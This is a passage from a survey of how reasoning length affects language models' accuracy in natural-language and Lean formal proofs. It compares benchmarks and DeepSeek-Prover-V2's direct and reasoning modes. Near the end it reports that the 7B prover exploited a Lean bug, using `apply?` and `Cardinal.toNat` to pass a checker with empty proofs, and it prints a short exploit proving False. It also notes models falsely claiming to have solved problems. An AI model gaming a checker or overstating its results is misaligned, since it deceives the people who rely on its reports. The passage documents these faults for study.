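*Let Me Think!* (Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues, 2025) makes a better case for exploration. The model receives a graph as a shuffled list of edges between randomly numbered points, along with a starting point and two possible targets. A path connects the start to exactly one target, and the model must identify which one. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

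Their first theorem assumes that L is not contained in TC⁰. One chain of polynomial length can then solve every such problem, while a majority vote over polynomially many chains of constant length can't reliably do better than guessing. Each short chain takes a constant number of passes, which a TC⁰ circuit can imitate, and counting the votes takes only one more majority gate. The comparison is extreme, though, since few people would limit a reasoning model to a constant number of tokens.

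For chains of intermediate length, Mirtaheri and colleagues assume that a model can learn about the graph only by looking up the neighbours of one point at a time. They then construct "bridge" graphs with d stages. In each stage, a short route of length l and a long route of length 2l lead to the next junction, and the two look the same at the start. The shortest path has length dl, but a walker who chooses routes at random needs about 1.5dl steps. To finish much sooner, the walker has to pick the short route at well over half of the junctions, and the chance of this shrinks exponentially with d. A chain whose budget is below 1.5dl by a fixed fraction is therefore barely better than a guess, and a majority vote would need exponentially many such chains. But when d is large, a single chain with a budget somewhat above 2dl almost always succeeds.

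In the experiments, each junction also had a dead end. Mirtaheri and colleagues trained four-layer transformers on three kinds of chain: the shortest path, a path that could include detours, and a full search with backtracking. On graphs with five stages, the model trained on full searches always found a valid path. The model trained on paths with detours found one 11% of the time, and the model trained on shortest paths never did. The shortest-path model did about as well as a random walk, which takes the shortest path through d stages with probability 1/(3 × 4^(d−1)), or 1 in 768 for five stages.

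The short chains were also tested with a checker that accepted any valid path to a target, which matters for formal proof because Lean does the same job. The success rate rose with the number of attempts as it would for independent tries, so short chains still needed exponentially many attempts to match one long search. Three general reasoning models with 32 billion parameters showed a similar pattern on a two-stage graph, with majority voting instead of a checker. They needed roughly a thousand tokens to do noticeably better than guessing, and with fewer tokens, extra votes hardly helped.

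The assumption that a model can query only one point at a time has experimental support but no proof, as Mirtaheri and colleagues acknowledge. They also say that the best balance of long and parallel chains probably depends on the problem.

### The break-even point when a checker exists

With a checker, many cheap attempts can also be a very good use of tokens, as in the earlier example of ten direct attempts against one reasoned attempt. To turn that example into a general rule, suppose a direct attempt solves a problem with probability p and costs one unit. A reasoned attempt solves it with probability q and costs c units. A budget of B units pays for B direct attempts, which all fail with probability (1 − p)^B, or for B/c reasoned attempts, which all fail with probability (1 − q)^(B/c). Reasoning is better if

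(1 − q)^(B/c) < (1 − p)^B

Raising both sides to the power c/B and rearranging gives

q > 1 − (1 − p)^c

The budget B has dropped out. For a single problem, whichever mode is better at one budget is better at every budget, provided it is large enough for at least one reasoned attempt and leaves no tokens over. The break-even values of q are:

| Direct success rate p | Reasoning costs 10 times as much | Reasoning costs 50 times as much |
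|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | 99.5% |
| 5% | 40% | 92% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 39% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.9% |

When p is small, the threshold is roughly cp, so an attempt that uses ten times as much compute has to be nearly ten times as likely to succeed. The 1% threshold in the last row is low, but it is still ten times 0.1%. Harder problems leave more room for improvement. At p = 50% and c = 10, reasoning would have to succeed more than 99.9% of the time. On the five-stage bridge graphs, p is about 0.13% for a model that tries to guess the shortest path, and a full search succeeds every time, so reasoning would be the better choice even if it used a few thousand times as much compute as a guess.

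Measuring computation in tokens tends to favour reasoning. In a standard transformer, the computation for attention grows with the square of the text's length, as *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (2026) points out, so one attempt of 10,000 tokens can take more computation than ten of 1,000. But ten attempts can also require up to ten runs of the proof checker.

The formula doesn't apply to ordinary questions with no checker, where the model or a vote has to choose among the answers. The evidence on such questions is mixed. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, *The Sequential Edge* (2025) found that repeated refinement beat voting by 6.6 to 8.9 percentage points at equal budgets of 2,000 to 16,000 tokens. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) found that several parallel chains beat one extended chain at a budget of 16,000 tokens. However, its extended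 chains came from making a model continue after it would have stopped, which is probably a poor use of a long chain.

### Easy and hard problems together

A benchmark contains problems of varying difficulty, and then the better mode can depend on the budget. Take an invented benchmark where half the problems are easy (p = 20%, q = 60%) and half are hard (p = 0.1%, q = 10%), with reasoning at ten times the cost. By the formula, direct mode is always better on the easy problems and reasoning mode is always better on the hard ones. Over the whole benchmark, the share of problems solved is:

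| Budget per problem, in direct attempts | Direct mode | Reasoning mode |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45% | 35% |
| 100 | 55% | 83% |
| 1,000 | 82% | 100% |

At the smallest budget, direct mode leads because it solves most of the easy problems. By 100 units both modes have solved almost all of those, so any difference between them comes from the hard ones. If training a model to reason has removed some rare approaches, as Yue and colleagues' results suggest it can, direct mode may catch up at very large budgets by solving problems that reasoning mode never solves.

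Hard problems also explain why the returns from extra attempts diminish slowly. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) show in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* that the chance of failing on a single problem falls exponentially with the number of attempts. The average failure rate over a benchmark can fall much more slowly, as a power of the number of attempts, if enough problems have a success rate close to zero.

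Each failure is therefore evidence that a problem is hard. *More Bang for the Buck* (Meir, Keidar and colleagues, 2026) proves that when many problems share one budget of independent attempts, the best plan is to try each problem once, set aside the solved ones, and repeat with the rest. The proof covers only one kind of attempt, but the same logic suggests starting in direct mode and using reasoning only on the problems still unsolved. In the invented benchmark, a problem still unsolved after ten direct attempts has a 90% chance of being a hard one. With 20 units per problem, ten direct attempts followed by one reasoned attempt solve 53% of the problems, compared with 50% for direct mode alone and 51.5% for reasoning alone. The real advantage would be larger, because problems solved early free up tokens for the others.

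This arithmetic assumes that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. Separate samples from one model do meet this condition on any given problem, but they may be so similar that extra ones are useless. If a prover starts every attempt with the same unworkable induction, its p for that theorem is close to zero, whatever its average over the benchmark. Using the benchmark average in the formula therefore makes the break-even value of q too high, unless every problem is equally hard.

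Attempts that can see earlier attempts aren't independent. *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that models given their previous answers did worse than models sampled in parallel, mainly because they tended to copy those answers and explored less.

### From constructed tasks to real proofs

The expressivity theorems show that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them. In practice, written steps therefore help with many more tasks than those the theorems prove need them. He and colleagues included a task that a shallow circuit can solve, yet their models without written steps got only a quarter of the answers right on long inputs. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, asked models to look up numbers in a list and add them, which in principle doesn't require long serial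 work either. DeepSeek-V3 couldn't reliably manage even four additions when it had to answer directly, while DeepSeek-R1 managed over 100 with written reasoning.

Real models also make mistakes as they write. If each step is right with probability 0.99 and the model never corrects itself, a chain of 100 steps is entirely right only 37% of the time. *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* (Laber, Shafi and colleagues, 2026) found that the success rate of DeepSeek-R1's distilled models fell roughly exponentially as addition problems and similar tasks got larger, even with written reasoning. Reflection could help a lot by catching errors, but the theorems don't cover this because their idealised transformers make no errors.

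There is decent evidence that models depend on what they write. He and colleagues replaced the finished reasoning of Qwen3-32B with filler and made it answer immediately. Its accuracy fell by 82 percentage points on AIME 2024 and by 69 on AIME 2025. The model couldn't write even a short solution, so the experiment shows that it needs some written working on these problems, but not that it needs thousands of tokens of exploration.

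A prover in direct mode writes its intermediate steps in the proof itself, for example as `have` lines. The theorems about transformers that write no intermediate steps therefore don't describe direct mode. But everything the prover writes in this mode has to be part of a valid proof, so it can't try an induction, see that it fails, and start again.

Proof search may also be harder than the tasks covered by these theoretical results. A chain of polynomial length is enough for problems in P, but for typical logical systems, deciding whether a statement has a proof below a given length is NP-complete. Unless P equals NP, no chain of polynomial length can always find a short proof when there is one. A prover has to rely on learned judgment about which approaches are promising, and the random numbering of the bridge graphs removes this kind of help. A model has little to search for if it immediately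 recognises the right Mathlib theorem, but the task is much more like a bridge graph when a proof needs several choices and the wrong ones look plausible until many lines later.

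## Evidence from mathematics in ordinary language

Most research on long reasoning concerns mathematics written in ordinary language, with no proof assistant to check it. By 2026, models that reason at length could write perfect solutions to olympiad problems. However, forcing a model to write more can make its answers worse.

### From worked steps to contest answers

In *To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024), Sprague, Yin and colleagues pooled results from more than 100 papers on written reasoning and ran their own tests on 14 models and 20 datasets. Writing out steps helped a lot in mathematics and symbolic logic but very little elsewhere. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, it made almost no difference unless the question or the model's response contained an equals sign.

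Most of these chains of thought were short. Sprague and colleagues found that much of the gain from chain of thought came from carrying out calculations and symbolic manipulations, and that a dedicated solver did this better. Some Lean tactics, such as `omega`, are solvers of this kind, so a prover may need fewer written steps for routine calculation.

Long chains brought much larger gains on contests with numerical answers, such as R1-Zero's gains on AIME 2024. *MathArena* (2025), a benchmark of newly released contest problems that models can't have seen in training, reports that GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro outperformed the top 1% of human participants. These models had more or better training as well as longer outputs, so their scores don't isolate the effect of length.

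### Correct answers and correct proofs

Contests like AIME grade only the final answer, so a model can get full marks with a bad argument. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) tested whether success on such contests carried over to proofs. They asked 11 reasoning models for full written proofs on the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), starting within hours of the problems' release. Each model tried each problem four times.

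The four judges had all been on a national olympiad team or reached the last stage of selection for one. Two of them independently marked each proof out of 7, using a scheme written in advance, and they saw the final proof without the reasoning text. The team also had three language models grade the proofs, giving them the marking scheme and a correct solution. Scores for some of the models, out of 42, were:

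| Model that wrote the proofs | Human judges | o4-mini as judge | o3-mini as judge | Cost of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) | 12.6 | 12.0 | 18.4 | $0.91 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.3 | 13.8 | 19.6 | $6.23 |
| o3 | 9.1 | 13.2 | 20.4 | $24.17 |
| o4-mini | 8.0 | 15.9 | 21.3 | $2.21 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (original) | 2.0 | 6.4 | 19.3 | $2.03 |
| o1-pro | 1.2 | 12.8 | 19.3 | $228.15 |
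| o3-mini | 0.9 | 11.1 | 19.5 | $1.11 |

The best score was 30%, from a model that came out after the problems were public. Seven of the 11 models scored below 5%, and only one of their 168 proofs earned full marks. The stronger models earned most of their points on problems 1 and 4, the two easiest.

All 11 models reason at length, so long reasoning clearly wasn't enough. Spending more didn't reliably help either, since o1-pro cost about 250 times as much as the May version of DeepSeek-R1 and scored a tenth as many points. (Prices also depend on what each company charges per token, so they are only a rough guide to length.)

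Flawed logic was the most common fault. Models also called crucial steps "trivial" or assumed that a pattern in small cases would hold in general. They almost always claimed to have solved the problem, whereas human contestants usually know when they haven't. Many models also used the same wrong strategy in all four attempts.

Petrov and colleagues attribute some of this to training that rewards a boxed final answer that a program can extract. On one problem, the model QwQ correctly found that all even numbers satisfied the condition, but boxed only the number 2. They suggest that GRPO itself may not be enough for rigorous proof. The reward seems more likely to be the cause than the algorithm, because giving full reward for a right answer does not penalize gaps in the argument. Provers trained with GRPO in Lean get the main reward only for a complete proof.

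### Progress since then

In July 2025, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35 out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). They solved five of the six problems within the contestants' time limit, according to Popular Science's *Human teens beat AI at an international math competition*. A year earlier, a DeepMind system had needed two to three days of computation to solve four. Gregor Dolinar, the IMO's president, said graders found the new solutions "clear, precise and most of them easy to follow".

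Publicly available models did much worse, scoring below 40% in *MathArena*'s grading of the same problems. Even so, the research group Epoch AI argued that the advance was less surprising than it looked. In its view, o3-mini had already shown much of what was needed to solve the 2025 USAMO problems, and minor improvements could turn this into full solutions.

USAMO scores rose quickly. On the 2026 problems, GPT-5.4 at its highest effort setting scored 95.24%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 74.4% and Claude Opus 4.6 47%, according to Enterprise DNA. A jury of three language models graded the answers, so the scores aren't strictly comparable with those human judges gave the year before.

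In July 2026, a model got full marks at the IMO for the first time. Chen (2026), in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, reports that dots-note-3.0, the lightest model in a family from the Chinese social media company RedNote, scored 42. RedNote submitted the solutions to the IMO organisers for grading and said the rules banned human help, according to InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей. Штучний інтелект вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026). Huawei also announced a perfect score, which only seven of the 666 human contestants achieved. The investor Deedy Das ran the problems through four other systems, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot, and reported 42 points for each.

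Claude Opus 5 also scored 42 on these problems, with no tools and an output limit of 256,000 tokens, according to the software company MindStudio. This limit is nearly eight times the one Ren and colleagues set when they trained DeepSeek-Prover-V2, but the model's actual output may have been shorter. Measuring how much length contributed to the score would require running the same model on the same problems with lower limits.

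Research mathematics was harder. In a June 2026 test called First Proof, AI systems attempted ten problems they hadn't seen before, and the best system solved six. Castelvecchi (2026), in *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*, judged this short of the top human experts, though stronger models have come out since. Paid experts spent two days at Harvard grading the answers. They counted a proof as basically correct if its flaws were minor and easy to fix, as journals do when they accept a paper with minor revisions. Scientific American notes that some answers were borderline by this standard.

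### Models that grade and repair their own proofs

Expert grading is too slow and expensive for reinforcement learning, which can need thousands of marks per round. Language models can grade proofs instead, but the USAMO results show that their marks can be very unreliable. o3-mini gave its own proofs 19.5 points, while human judges gave them 0.9. o4-mini was much closer to the human judges overall but favoured proofs by OpenAI's models, awarding them 41.3% more points. A model trained on grades like these would probably learn to write flawed proofs that look convincing.

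Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) tackled this problem in *DeepSeekMath-V2* by training the grader as well:

1. A verifier model reads a proof, lists its flaws, and gives it 1 if it is complete, 0.5 if it is sound apart from minor gaps, and 0 if it has a fatal error. Scores from human experts provide the initial training signal.
2. Another model checks whether the listed flaws are real. Without this check, the verifier could earn its reward by giving the right score and making up the reasons.
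3. The model that writes proofs gets the verifier's score as its reward. It must also grade its own proof, and it earns more by admitting an error than by falsely claiming success.
4. At test time, the model writes a proof, looks for flaws, and revises it, over many rounds.

Using a large amount of computation, this system scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition and solved five of the six problems from the 2025 IMO. This is good evidence that reflection can help when training rewards accurate self-criticism. But much of the computation went into generating many candidate proofs and grading them repeatedly, so the result isn't specific evidence for the value of a single long chain of thought. A Lean prover gets a more reliable verdict without this training, but a bare rejection from Lean doesn't show how to improve the plan.

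### When more reasoning makes answers worse

*Does Thinking More always Help?* reports a direct test of how reasoning length affects accuracy. The test used school and competition math problems and three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. It lengthened their reasoning through budget forcing, which adds "Wait" each time a model is about to stop. On GSM8K, the smallest model normally wrote 385 tokens of reasoning and answered 82.2% of the problems correctly. Its accuracy rose to 87.3% at about 1,100 tokens, then fell to 70.3% at about 16,000.

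Dividing 16,000 tokens among independent chains and taking a majority vote raised the smallest model's accuracy on GSM8K by 10.1 percentage points over its normal level. Using the same number of tokens on a single extended chain lowered it by 11.8 points.

The paper's explanation is that extra reasoning spreads the model's answers more widely. In its simplified picture, answers are points on a line. The model's answers follow a normal distribution, and the reward follows a bell curve around the best answer. The expected reward is then

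(1/√(2πs)) · exp(−d²/(2s))

where d is the distance between the centres of the two curves and s is the sum of their variances. As a function of s, this is largest at s = d². If the model's typical answer is far from the best one, more spread helps until s reaches d² and hurts after that. If the typical answer is already close, more spread only hurts.

Measurements on MATH-500 fit this account. The entropy of the smallest model's answers, which measures how widely they vary, rose from 0.02 to 0.12 as accuracy improved by 1.5 points. When the model was forced to reason even longer, entropy rose to 3.0 and accuracy fell to 78.3%, about 5 points below its normal level.

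The paper's description of the early gain as an illusion seems too strong. A model that gives the right answer more often is more useful whatever the mechanism, and a close answer to most maths questions earns no credit. Spread is also less harmful in formal proof, where one success is enough, and it could even help if some of the added variety consists of valid proofs. Majority voting doesn't transfer to formal proof, because two correct proofs of a theorem rarely match word for word.

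The decline may depend more on what the model has to read than on how long it reasons. In *Thinking Long, but Short*, Metel, Cui and colleagues (2026) also forced models to keep rethinking, but kept only the problem, the first chain of reasoning and the shortest of the later reconsiderations in the model's working memory. With distilled models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, accuracy over five reasoning tasks rose above the best result from ordinary forced continuation and stayed fairly steady as the reasoning went on. Earlier failed attempts therefore seem to cause at least part of the decline when they stay in memory. Both experiments used small models, and neither shows how a model trained to use 100,000 tokens well would behave.

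### Why repeated attempts get stuck

A model can also use tokens in sequence by writing a full answer, reviewing it, and writing another. *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (Rance, Pizzati and colleagues, 2026) studies three methods of this kind. In the first, the model summarises its last answer and tries again. In the second, it criticises the answer and revises it. The third keeps a pool of answers and combines random selections from it.

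They ran each method with three models on two sets of olympiad-style questions and a set of games, then grouped answers with similar meanings to see how the runs moved between groups. Many runs reached what they call an attractor, a set of answers that the method rarely leaves. On average, 53.8% of runs reached one within the first four rounds, ranging from 23.3% to 88.7% across individual combinations of method, model and benchmark.

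Getting stuck in an attractor lowers accuracy only if the answer there is wrong. To estimate how often this happens, Rance and colleagues compared pairs of runs on the same question that had both ended in attractors. In 15.4% of pairs, one attractor contained only wrong answers and the other didn't. So at least 7.7% of attractors kept the model on a wrong answer to a question it could solve. Since 74.7% of runs ended in an attractor, escaping these attractors could raise accuracy by at least 5.8 percentage points.

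A likely cause is that models reuse the reasoning already in their context, much as *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* found that they copy earlier answers. Rance and colleagues therefore switched between models at random from one call to the next, reasoning that one model may not repeat the same ideas as another. This cut the share of runs that got stuck early by 21.2 percentage points. The share of problems on which the mixed runs found a correct answer at some stage was also 3.3 percentage points higher than with the same number of independent attempts.

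Simple mixing didn't improve the final answers, because the models also abandoned correct ones. Changing the mix during a run fixed this and added about 2 points to final accuracy on two of the benchmarks. Abandoning correct answers wouldn't matter for a prover, because the run would end as soon as Lean accepted a valid proof. The methods in the study also had no outside feedback. An error message from Lean would give the model information that its previous answer didn't contain, which might be enough to break the loop.

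### Long outputs and hard problems

Several studies have found that correct answers are shorter on average than wrong ones. The usual reply is that hard problems produce both long outputs and wrong answers. Suppose a model uses 3,000 tokens on easy problems and gets 90% right, and uses 15,000 on hard ones and gets 30% right. Long outputs would appear to hurt accuracy over the whole set, even if cutting them short would lower accuracy on the hard problems from 30% to 5%.

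Results from Laber and colleagues support this reply. They controlled the difficulty, for example by asking models to add between 2 and 500 numbers, and measured output length only for correct answers. Length grew roughly as a power of the problem's size, so outputs were often long simply because the problem was large. Larger models solved larger problems but showed little sign of using fewer tokens on them.

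Problem difficulty can't be the whole explanation, though. Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025), whose results Metel and colleagues summarise, sampled many solutions to each problem and sorted them by length. Each problem had its own best range of lengths, and accuracy was substantially lower for solutions longer than that. Comparing solutions to the same problem removes differences in difficulty, but it doesn't show that length causes errors. An early error may instead lead to a longer solution, because the model generates more text in attempting to correct it.

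Forcing "Wait" on the same questions settles the direction of cause, but changing a model's own effort setting is a more natural way to vary reasoning length. Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) did this with factual questions in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, and found that o4-mini's accuracy hardly changed when it wrote more than eight times as many reasoning tokens. Factual recall is a poor guide to mathematics in general, but a prover faces a very similar task when it has to recall the exact name of a Mathlib theorem.

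### From written solutions to Lean

A prover could benefit from long reasoning more or less than these results suggest, mainly because a written solution can skip steps that Lean requires. A contestant may write "assume without loss of generality that a ≤ b" and lose no marks if the problem is symmetric. Lean's `wlog` tactic makes the same assumption but requires a proof that the remaining case follows from this one. Subtraction of natural numbers also stops at zero in Lean, so 2 − 3 is 0, and a proof may have to show that one number is at least as large as the other before using a familiar identity.

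Models can therefore solve a problem in words and still fail to prove it in Lean. Long reasoning might help close this gap if the model uses it to anticipate missing cases and type errors. But the model could also use it all on a mathematical plan that was already good enough, and still have to guess at the code. An IMO grader would give the same mark in both cases, so IMO marks can't distinguish between them.

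## Experiments that switch the reasoning on and off in one prover

Lean checks the code as well as the mathematics, so a simple way to test whether reasoning helps a prover is to run it with and without the reasoning text and count the proofs that Lean accepts. Only the prompt changes between runs, while the weights, problems, Lean version and number of attempts stay the same.

The direct prompt for DeepSeek-Prover-V2 is only an instruction to complete a Lean theorem. The reasoning prompt adds an instruction to write a detailed proof plan before the code, with the main ideas and intermediate lemmas. Ren and colleagues print one response to the reasoning prompt, for a 1992 IMO problem. The problem is to prove that if 1 < p < q < r are integers and (p − 1)(q − 1)(r − 1) divides pqr − 1, then (p, q, r) is (2, 4, 8) or (3, 5, 15).

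The model goes through the cases in ordinary mathematics, summarises its plan, drafts a Lean sketch with `sorry` in the gaps, and writes the full proof. At one point it writes that a case with p = 2 has no solutions, which would rule out (2, 4, 8). It then corrects the equation and finds the missing solution.

### What the comparison controls for

Comparing two modes of one model removes most of the differences, such as size and knowledge of Mathlib, that make separate provers hard to compare. The modes still differ in compute per attempt, since a reasoning attempt by DeepSeek-Prover-V2 uses about ten times as many tokens as a direct one.

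The two modes may also have had unequal training. Ren and colleagues describe DeepSeek-Prover-V2's reinforcement learning as a way to improve reasoning mode and do not mention direct-mode prompts. This extra training could explain some of the difference between the modes, and direct mode might do better with its own reinforcement learning.

Even in direct mode, the 671B model often adds short comments in ordinary language to its proofs. Ren and colleagues compare these comments to implicit reasoning. Their example, a proof of a 1963 IMO problem about cosines, includes such comments along with some lines that do nothing, such as one proving that cos(2π/7) equals itself.

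Reasoning can also improve direct mode through the training data. DeepSeek-V3's written plans helped produce proofs of hard theorems, and the prover's direct mode then learned from those proofs. Switching off the reasoning text doesn't remove this benefit, so the experiment measures only what reasoning adds while the model works on a new problem.

Comparing a prover's two modes doesn't always isolate the effect of reasoning. *Goedel-Prover-V2*, for example, describes a standard mode and a self-correction mode that gives the model Lean's error messages.

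### A small difference in 2024

*DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5* (Xin, Ren and colleagues, 2024), an earlier prover from the same company, had both modes, but its reasoning was much shorter and was written as comments inside the proof. Another model annotated the training proofs with a full solution at the top and explanations before individual tactics. Each attempt was limited to 2,048 tokens, which left little room for exploration.

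Training was more even across the two modes than it was for DeepSeek-Prover-V2. Reinforcement learning used about 4,500 theorems, each paired with both prompts. With 128 attempts per problem, the trained model scored 51.6% on miniF2F in reasoning mode and 50.5% in direct mode. On ProofNet, the scores were 18.2% and 17.5%.

Xin and colleagues conclude that reasoning significantly improves the planning and writing of proofs. That conclusion seems too strong, since the differences are about one point and the standard deviations are around half a point. Before reinforcement learning, the two modes scored the same on ProofNet and differed by 0.6 points on miniF2F.

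### DeepSeek-Prover-V2 on miniF2F

The difference is much larger in DeepSeek-Prover-V2, which can write thousands of tokens of reasoning. These are its scores on miniF2F's 244 test problems:

| Attempts per problem | 7B, direct | 7B, reasoning | 671B, direct | 671B, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.5% | 58.6% | 59.5% | 61.9% |
| 32 | 68.0% | 75.6% | 73.8% | 82.4% |
| 1,024 | 73.2% | 79.9% | 76.7% | 86.6% |
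| 8,192 | 75.0% | 82.0% | 78.3% | 88.9% |

With a single attempt, the 671B model gains only 2.4 points from reasoning. This could easily be noise, since the standard deviations of the two scores are 1.4 and 1.6 points. The gain is 8.6 points at 32 attempts, which is far too large to be noise, and 10.6 points at 8,192 attempts, with 217 problems solved with reasoning and 191 without. Both model sizes solved more problems in 32 attempts with reasoning than in 8,192 without it.

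This is quite different from what Ma and colleagues found with a general reasoning model, where direct mode did about as well as reasoning mode on miniF2F at every k up to 32. With DeepSeek-Prover-V2, direct mode falls further behind as the number of attempts grows. If reasoning only made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve in direct mode, direct mode should catch up with more attempts. Reasoning mode must therefore be solving some problems that direct mode almost never solves.

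This result also differs from what Yue and colleagues found in ordinary mathematics, where models trained by reinforcement learning fell behind their base models when both had many attempts. Reasoning mode had at least as much reinforcement learning as direct mode, but it still led at 8,192 attempts. Xin and colleagues also report that reinforcement learning improved their prover at every number of attempts, and contrast this with ordinary mathematics.

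The 671B model's reasoning mode may gain little at one attempt because it solves the extra problems only some of the time. Suppose both modes are equally reliable on every problem that direct mode can solve. Reasoning mode's 2.4-point gain at one attempt would then come entirely from the problems that only it solves, which make up 10.6% of the test set. An attempt at one of these problems would succeed about 23% of the time on average (2.4/10.6), so most of the benefit of reasoning would appear within 32 attempts but little of it in one.

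Alternatively, reasoning mode may lose some easy problems by overcomplicating them and make up for this on the hard ones. Success rates for individual problems would show which account is right. Ren and colleagues do break down the 671B model's best results by source. It solved 128 of the 130 problems from MATH, a collection of competition-style questions, and 10 of the 20 from the IMO. The MATH problems make up more than half of the test set, and the model solved nearly all of them, which leaves less room for a difference between the modes.

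Training may have improved the small prover more than turning on reasoning did. The 7B version started from the same base model as DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, but its direct mode scored 68.0% with 32 attempts, while the older prover's direct mode scored 50.5% with 128. That 17.5-point gain is more than twice the 7.6 points that reasoning added, though the comparison is rough because the two provers were tested on different versions of miniF2F.

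### Results on other benchmarks

Ren and colleagues compared the modes on four more benchmarks. These include ProverBench, a set of 325 mostly textbook problems that they assembled, and CombiBench, which has 100 competition problems in combinatorics.

| Benchmark | Attempts | 7B, direct | 7B, reasoning | 671B, direct | 671B, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofNet | 32 | 21.6% | 23.0% | 23.8% | 30.5% |
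| ProofNet | 1,024 | 24.7% | 29.6% | 31.2% | 37.1% |
| PutnamBench (658 problems) | 32 | 11 | 9 | 9 | 22 |
| PutnamBench (658 problems) | 1,024 | 23 | 11 | 16 | 49 |
| ProverBench | 32 | 47.7% | 49.0% | 49.5% | 52.9% |
| ProverBench | 512 | 49.5% | 51.7% | 52.3% | 59.1% |
| CombiBench (100 problems) | 16 | 8 | 10 | 9 | 12 |

The 671B model does better with reasoning in every row. On PutnamBench, the hardest of these benchmarks, reasoning tripled the number of problems solved with 1,024 attempts. The gain in percentage points is smaller than on miniF2F (5 points, compared with about 10) because the model fails on most Putnam problems in either mode. By the break-even rule, the ratio between the solve rates with and without reasoning matters more than the difference between them when deciding how to allocate computing to hard problems.

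The smaller model usually gains less. On ProofNet with 32 attempts, reasoning adds 1.4 points for the 7B model and 6.7 for the 671B model. A small model may write worse plans or be less able to turn a good plan into Lean. The CombiBench differences of two or three problems are too small to support much of a conclusion.

ProverBench includes 15 problems from recent AIME contests. With 512 attempts, the 671B model solved 6 with reasoning and 2 without. DeepSeek-V3 answered 8 correctly in ordinary language by majority vote over 16 answers. The prover had an advantage because the Lean statements contained the correct answers, but it still had to produce complete proofs.

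Some of the formal statements in these benchmarks are wrong. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, ran automatic checkers on ProverBench and got 370 warnings. The checkers proved that 208 of these were real defects, most of them involving unsound axioms. The original wording of one ProverBench problem had two variables swapped in a formula.

Faults like these affect the absolute scores more than the comparison between modes. Both modes fail on an impossible statement and probably succeed on a trivial one, so such faults would normally make the difference between them look smaller. The comparison becomes misleading if one mode is better at finding the flaw.

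### The bug behind some of the 7B model's proofs

The 7B model's PutnamBench result is the only one in the table that was better without reasoning. With 1,024 attempts, the model solved 23 problems in direct mode and only 11 with reasoning. The much larger 671B model hadn't solved 13 of those 23.

In the first version of their paper, Ren and colleagues presented this as a skill the small model had discovered through reinforcement learning. Its proofs often used `Cardinal.toNat`, a function that converts a cardinal (the size of a possibly infinite set) into a natural number. They did not see this technique in the larger model's proofs.

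Two of the proofs appeared in the paper's appendix. The day after the model's release, Wang Jingting pointed out in the Lean community's Zulip thread *DeepSeek-Prover V2* (2025) that both proofs relied on `apply?` and seemed to prove nothing of substance.

The `apply?` tactic helps people write proofs by searching the library for theorems that might apply to the current goal and printing suggestions. If none of them finishes the goal, it closes the goal with a hidden `sorry` so that the user can keep working. Lean then normally warns that the proof uses `sorry`.

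In Lean 4.9.0, the version that Ren and colleagues used, this warning could disappear if the proof also involved an unresolved universe. Universes are levels into which Lean sorts its types, to avoid paradoxes like the set of all sets. Every cardinal belongs to some universe, so `Cardinal.toNat` can bring one into a proof whose statement never mentions any. When this happened together with a failed `apply?`, Lean printed no warning or error and quietly left the theorem out of its records. Thomas Zhu, another user in the thread, found a very short example:

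```
theorem f : False := by
  have := Type*
  apply?
```

The statement `False` has no proof. The second line introduces an unresolved universe, and `apply?` supplies the hidden `sorry`. Lean 4.9.0 ran this without an error message.

The bug was in Lean's front end, which reads code and reports problems, and the kernel never received a false proof. The bug caused harm because the prover's checking program apparently treated the absence of error messages as confirmation that the proof was correct. Rute (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List*, notes that checking which axioms the theorem used would have exposed the problem, because Lean would have reported that no such theorem existed.

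If the same program supplied the rewards during training, GRPO would have reinforced this trick just like a useful proof technique.

Accounts differ on which versions of Lean had the bug. The testers in the Zulip thread found it in versions up to 4.12.0, while Ammanamanchi and colleagues say it affected versions before 4.20.0. During the same investigation, Zhu found a separate bug in version 4.19 that made the command for listing axioms miss a `sorry`, which may explain the later cutoff.

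### How many proofs were bad

Lean users identified three bad proofs. Two were the 7B model's PutnamBench proofs from the appendix. The third was a proof of an inequality between averages in miniF2F's validation set, which is separate from the test set. Some users suspected that the 671B model wrote the third, but this isn't clear, because Ren and colleagues collected the validation results during training that also used a 7B prover.

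Zhu strongly suspected that many more of the 7B model's proofs, all those with `Cardinal.toNat`, had the same fault. Ren and colleagues later revised their paper to acknowledge that the 7B model had used the bug on several PutnamBench problems.

For a while the doubts extended to the main result as well. InfoQ (2025) quoted Elliot Glazer, lead mathematician at Epoch AI, who raised concerns about faulty formal statements and about the PutnamBench proofs. Later checks mostly cleared the larger model:

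- **miniF2F:** A volunteer ran the published solutions through SafeVerify, a tool that replays each proof through the kernel and checks that it proves the intended theorem. The only bad proof was the one already known from the validation set, so the 671B model's 88.9% on the test set stands.
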